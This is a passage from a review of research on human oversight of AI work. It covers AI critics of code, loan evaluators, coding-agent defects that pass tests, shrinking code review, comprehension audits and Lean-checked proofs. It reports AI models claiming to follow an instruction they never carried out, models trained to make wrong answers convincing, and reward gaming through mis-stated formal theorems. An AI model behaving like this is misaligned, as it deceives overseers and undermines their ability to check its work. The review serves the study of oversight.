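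For part of the test, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other criticisms were valid, and they accepted about the same share from reviewers with help (71%) as from those without (73%). Because assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

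The reviewers had the source text and could read it, but were told to read only as much as they needed. The critiques therefore replaced careful reading, and reviewers took about as long with them as without them. Their situation was closer to that of the readers who had five minutes for a long story than to that of a layperson with a legal memo, since anyone can check whether a story mentions Minecraft.

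Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critic may therefore detect a problem without giving the overseer anything to check.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of programs. To get programs with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good, which reduces the danger of training a critic to win approval. Versions trained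 without planted bugs did much worse.

One of the paper's examples is a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A programmer who would not have noticed this problem can confirm it in seconds.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were experienced contractors who reported a median of five years' work in Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap, in order of importance, to reviewers writing fewer comments, sometimes not knowing the software library, and missing bugs that were very hard to see. So the AI help mainly made up for the reviewers' limited effort, and to a lesser extent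 for their missing knowledge.

The models also invented more bugs than people did and raised more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this by choosing, from 28 draft critiques, the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between the two would be best for training an AI.

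Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques by people working alone. Going by the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, they should have done worse than the AI alone, because the AI was better than people at finding bugs. The reviewers may have avoided this because they had a different job from the AI, checking claims it had already made.

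Whether that is enough depends on how common errors are. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones (both rates are invented). If 25 programs in 100 are faulty, 20 of the critic's 35 reports are correct. If only 5 are faulty, 4 of its 23 reports are correct, and an overseer who trusts them all will reject 19 sound programs to catch 4 faulty ones.

CriticGPT's results on real ChatGPT training data show the same difficulty. The researchers ran it on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

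The fourfold difference overstates how much reading a critique helps a reviewer, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The 24% also means that about three in four reports turned up nothing serious. The data had no answer key, so some of the 24% may be cases where a plausible but false critique persuaded the reviewer.

Neither OpenAI study tested whether the critiques led to a better AI. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. A critique gives the overseer information and can save effort, but the overseer has to be able to check it. The judges did this in the successful debates that Elasky and colleagues ran in 2026 with much stronger models.

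### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can also change when overseers see the AI's help without changing the help itself. Most people who check an AI's work read its answer first, which can steer what they look for. If overseers must commit to a verdict before they see the AI's, its answer can't influence their first impression. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as finding that this requirement can reduce over-reliance.

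Asking overseers to give their own answer before they see the AI's should help in two ways. It raises effort, because they can't approve the AI's answer without first thinking about the problem, and it reduces bias, because they first look at the evidence without knowing the AI's answer. But it gives them no new knowledge, so overseers who don't know enough to judge the problem will still be guessing.

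Deciding before seeing the AI's output doesn't stop people from changing their minds afterwards. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers and the participants in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study all decided first, and the AI still swayed them towards wrong answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's output before deciding, so we don't know whether people would have deferred even more in that case.

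A developer who collects verdicts as training data has another reason to ask overseers for a verdict before they see the AI's answer. That verdict cannot be a copy of the answer, as many probably were in Holstein and colleagues' photograph experiment. The developer can also compare it with the final verdict to see which way the AI swayed the overseer and how often that was an improvement. The drawback is that overseers spend time on problems that the AI would have got right anyway.

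### Loan officers who could see the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with the help of an algorithm. According to Lu's web page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, every evaluator made an independent decision, received the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

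ASU News' interview with Lu, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, introduces the study as showing that loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. But in Lu's account, the experiment varied whether the officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation, and nobody urged them to be sceptical.

The algorithm was already very accurate, but Lu reports that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, which is unusual when the AI is strong. The gain came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's rationale made their disagreements with it more accurate but not much more frequent. They were most likely to overrule it, and to be right to do so, when the factors it stated contradicted each other. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed too often.

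In signal detection terms, the rationale raised sensitivity and left the cut-off roughly where it was. General encouragement to be sceptical would be more likely to move the cut-off and so cause the excessive disagreement that did harm. The improvement came mainly from evaluators turning away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default.

This looks like the opposite of Jain and colleagues' result, in which showing people the AI's reasoning misled them. Several differences could explain this. Unlike Jain and colleagues' raters, the lenders' evaluators had decided each case before they saw the algorithm's view. The lenders' algorithm also disclosed factors that could visibly conflict, whereas a language model writes a usually consistent explanation to support its verdict. Training on approval may remove these visible conflicts, since it made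 the arguments of Wen and colleagues' reading model more consistent.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed the records of a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after an AI gives its recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, meaning things about a borrower that are hard to put into numbers. They added less when they were mentally tired, disliked relying on algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the company's.

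Those factors correspond closely to knowledge, effort, bias and the overseer's incentives. This was not an experiment, so officers who gathered more information may also have been better at the job in other ways. The officers' advantage was knowledge that the AI did not have, and a layperson checking an AI's legal or medical answer usually has no such knowledge.

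## Observed oversight in software, research and mathematics

In most experiments on oversight, people answer short questions one at a time and lose at most a bonus for a wrong answer. At work, an overseer may have to read dozens of AI-written changes in a week, each longer than an exam question, and explain any failures to colleagues. Studies of real work show how people check under those conditions, but usually not how accurately, because nobody knows how much of the approved work was wrong. They also seldom have a comparison group that did the same work under different rules. Software is the easiest place to study oversight, since programmers already review one another's code and the reviews leave a record.

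### Defects that pass the tests

Researchers can study realistic work in the laboratory and still know which answers are correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that edits the program itself. The agent's program was correct on two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks on two others, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

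One program calculated what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. Another program merged overlapping class times but also wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people fixed that.

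Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). The table shows where each attempt ended.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
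| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants produced evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect in 35 of the 71 attempts, so the paper's conclusion goes too far in suggesting that they never did. But in 34 of the 43 failures, they had produced no such evidence. Most of these participants had done some checking, but had chosen checks that the faulty program was bound to pass.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Average confidence on each task was between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5, while the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5, so a manager who sent only work rated below 4 to a specialist would have caught nine failures. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average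 they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings did not show which people were more thorough than others.

Knowledge and effort both seem to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

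After three tasks, participants learned how their programs had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. That suspicion is reasonable when a third of the tasks hide a defect, but a programmer whose agent is nearly always right has much less reason for it. Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference could well shrink in a larger study.

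### Rules of thumb

The laboratory tasks were short and, according to one participant, felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they check the results of the coding agents they use in their jobs. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and twelve worked at the same company as the researchers.

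The developers set limits before an agent starts, agree a plan with it, sometimes watch it work, and review what it produces. They rarely watched, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most of what they said concerned the final review, where they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan is good, the code is good.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the output and the agent's summary will show whether something is wrong.
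- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

The rule of accepting code that passes its tests would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, since all of the defective programs passed the automatic checks. Several developers said the rule was only as good as the tests.

The rule about unfamiliar subjects is closest to the layperson's position. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Someone who can't tell good Go from bad may do best to accept the code, but colleagues who see the approval may think a competent person has checked it. Another developer gives two different agents the same request and feels safer when they agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents' mistakes are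 unrelated.

Developers also put more effort into checking when more was at stake. One read every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Asking for a correction took a lot of work, because the agent might change other parts of the program and the developer then had to read it all again. Beck and colleagues found pressure to approve when they made people type in a correct figure, and that pressure is therefore probably stronger for these developers.

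These accounts are self-reported and mostly from one well-funded company, and nobody counted the errors people missed. They also describe agents from mid-2025, and people now give agents longer tasks whose output is harder to skim.

### Twice the output and fewer readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to study what happens to review when the volume of code changes rises. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double its output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

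By April 2026, output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, about 1.5 times, and some of their methods give lower figures. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company handled the extra reviewing.

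| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Approval without a comment can follow a careful reading, so the table doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

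The share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed, and the share that undid an earlier change (a revert) fell slightly. The merge rate can't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because it measures how often reviewers approved changes, not whether they were right, and it would be high even if they approved everything.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the verdict, but they count only the faults that somebody finds:

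share of changes reverted = share that are faulty × chance that someone notices the fault and reverts the change

The revert rate can stay the same even if more merged changes are faulty. If 2% are faulty and people revert half of those, the rate is 1%. If 4% are faulty and people revert a quarter, it is still 1%. If people read less of what they merge, more changes could plausibly be faulty and a smaller share of the faulty ones reverted, since people who have read a change are more likely to recognise its faults later. People will notice a crash either way, but they may not notice for months that a program ignores refunds.

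He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same group of files. They call this only suggestive, because they couldn't see which files each change touched. They read their results together as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the earlier human reviews may have caught little, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. To tell these explanations apart, experts would need to closely examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no person had reviewed.

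There was no similar company that adopted AI but kept its old review rules to compare this one with. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI use, so it is probably an unusual case. But public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software, also shows reviewers paying less attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% where they detected AI use and by 54% elsewhere. Where they detected no AI use, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed stayed near 80%, so a count of reviews would not have shown the change. Some of the code in that group was probably AI-written too, because developers don't always leave a trace of their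 AI use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. All five agents' requests merged faster, possibly because the agents handled smaller and better-defined jobs. In the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month.

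### Judging how the work was done

Overseers often approve a method as well as a result. An auditor may ask an AI to open 50 files one at a time, because reading each file is the point of the audit. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models instructions of this kind and compared what they wrote with the log of what they did. In 60 sessions without extra emphasis on the instruction, none of the models complied. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open the files individually in all ten of its sessions but never did. A single correcting message was enough to make the models comply, and they are now old, so the rates may not describe current systems.

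Shin then asked volunteers to judge 29 pairs of sessions from the written output alone, deciding whether the AI had followed the instruction, had only claimed to, or had followed it in part. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 in which the AI had complied. They also barely agreed with one another, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

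This result needs caution. Shin recruited ten raters but left one, who had information about the logs, out of the headline figures. With all ten, the kappa was 0.07. The raters were not experts, and Shin designed the test and is the paper's only author. There were also too few sessions for a score of zero to mean much. If a majority means at least five of the nine, raters guessing at random among the three categories would also have identified none of the 15 about one time in ten. Raters who suspected every session would have identified none too. Neither the kappa nor the score of zero can separate guessing from a shared leaning towards suspicion.

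Shin supports the result with a theorem that a verdict based only on the text cannot recover any of the AI's behaviour that leaves no trace in it. The theorem holds for the same reason that Mahran's overseers can't tell apart inputs that look identical. A text can still contain clues, so the theorem doesn't show that every false claim is undetectable, although the paper sometimes implies this. Six AI judges that read the same sessions were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing, and the best reached 60%. An automatic comparison of the instruction with the log was right at least 95% of the time.

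A log of the AI's actions helps an overseer more than reading its work more closely would. A layperson who can't judge an audit can still see from the log that the AI opened one file instead of 50. The log doesn't show whether the AI understood a file it opened, so an overseer can use it to check only which actions the AI took.

### Researchers judging papers on their own question

Research is harder to check than a list of opened files, and few people know enough to check it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the best-informed overseers they could find. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its work as if reviewing it for a conference. The authors had spent months on these questions, and the agent could not look up their answers.

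The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected that the agent had chosen its data and experiments without good reason and that its conclusions did not follow from the evidence. It had abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and then presented the weak negative results as findings.

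A layperson could have read those papers and seen working code, experiments, tables and a conclusion. To notice that the dataset was too small to justify the conclusion, they would have needed to know what a convincing test looked like. This is the same gap in knowledge that stopped most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, but in a much harder subject.

The agent sent its drafts to other AI systems for dozens of rounds of review, and no review recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors raised later, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing results. An overseer without the authors' knowledge could therefore have learned a lot from the AI reviews, but might have struggled to tell which objections were fatal.

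The test used only two papers, and both were bad, so it could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. Someone who rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases but argue that the papers were so poor that the verdicts are still reliable. Both papers also broke the conference's technical rules, even though the agent had instructions on length. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. A paper with one subtle error would be a better test of the reviewers.

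Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. AI makes this inconsistency easy to exploit because producing an extra paper takes little effort. If reviewers accept a weak paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can then announce it without mentioning the rejections.

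The authors had an advantage because they had already done the research themselves. This makes the method a good way to measure AI, but a poor model for routine oversight, where people use the AI because nobody has answered the question yet.

### Asking staff to explain the work

AI companies already let AI do much of their own research. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, its AI "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. In those cases a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, but the definition does not require that person to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They expect that the volume of AI output will probably overwhelm human oversight before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

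A proposed check called a comprehension audit tests whether a company's staff understand their own work. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to the way the company trains its models, and study it. They then call the staff responsible to a meeting at short notice and ask them to explain it without help from AI. The staff should know in depth how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why they made the choices they did, and they should be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that reliably. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

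Auditors would only need to sample. If a share f of all the work would fail and the auditors pick n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Finding at least one failure with 99% probability takes 17 random audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. A small number of random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but would probably miss a single badly understood project.

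The comprehension audit addresses both knowledge and effort. Staff who expect to explain their work have a reason to read it. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. However, understanding the work doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on it. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw clear evidence of a defect and misread it. The auditors must also understand the work, and few people can. No one has tried such an audit yet, so it is unclear what one would cost or how well it would find real problems.

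Bodkin and colleagues also say that no leading AI company has documented using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production, though companies may well use methods they haven't published. OpenAI tried its CriticGPT model on real training data, but only as an experiment. If the claim is right, most of the methods that researchers have tested on laypeople remain untested where they would matter most.

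### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a computer can take over the hardest part of the overseer's job when the author writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check.

A human or AI first writes the theorem in Lean as a formal statement and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted. Unless the kernel has a bug, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, however badly the proof is written. People can therefore rely on the result without understanding the proof, as long as they trust the kernel, which many people have examined.

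The kernel can also supply the reward in training. Wen and colleagues' models learned to make wrong answers convincing, but doing so would earn a model no reward from the kernel.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author claims. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI's formal version is instead that every such number is the sum of two numbers, at least one of which is prime. This is trivial to prove, because any such number is 2 plus another number, and 2 is prime. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the title and that the kernel had accepted the proof would think the AI had solved the problem. If the AI writes the statement as well as the proof, training could reward it for this kind of error.

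Other slips are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else. A theorem may also have conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but uninformative. An author can add an axiom that assumes the difficult part, although a Lean command lists the axioms a proof depends on.

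So the overseer still has to read something, but usually much less than the proof. How much knowledge this takes depends on the subject. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can find the mistake in the Goldbach example. But a theorem in an advanced branch of geometry may concern objects that take many pages to define. To judge its formal version, a reader would have to check those definitions and everything they depend on, which is work for a specialist. The reading also takes time. If each statement took an hour, one person would need ten working weeks to read 400 of them, not counting the time to judge whether the results were new or interesting.

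If a result has no formal proof, a reader still has to follow the argument, and a non-specialist can only judge how convincing it sounds.

In software, too, the work is separate from the description of what it should do. Tests try a program on a few inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them, but both check the program only against the requirement that somebody wrote down. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, nobody would have to look at the code. A proof that the billing program added up all charges and left out all cancellations would have been valid even for the version that ignored refunds.

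Overseers can reduce the risk by having an expert write the formal statement before the AI starts on the proof. They can also test the statement on a case where a correct version and a faulty one would give different answers, which is how the billing error was exposed. Goldbach's conjecture does not extend to all odd numbers. For example, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but the faulty version holds for it because 11 is 2 plus 9 and 2 is prime. A reader who tried 11 would find the mistake in a minute without reading the proof.
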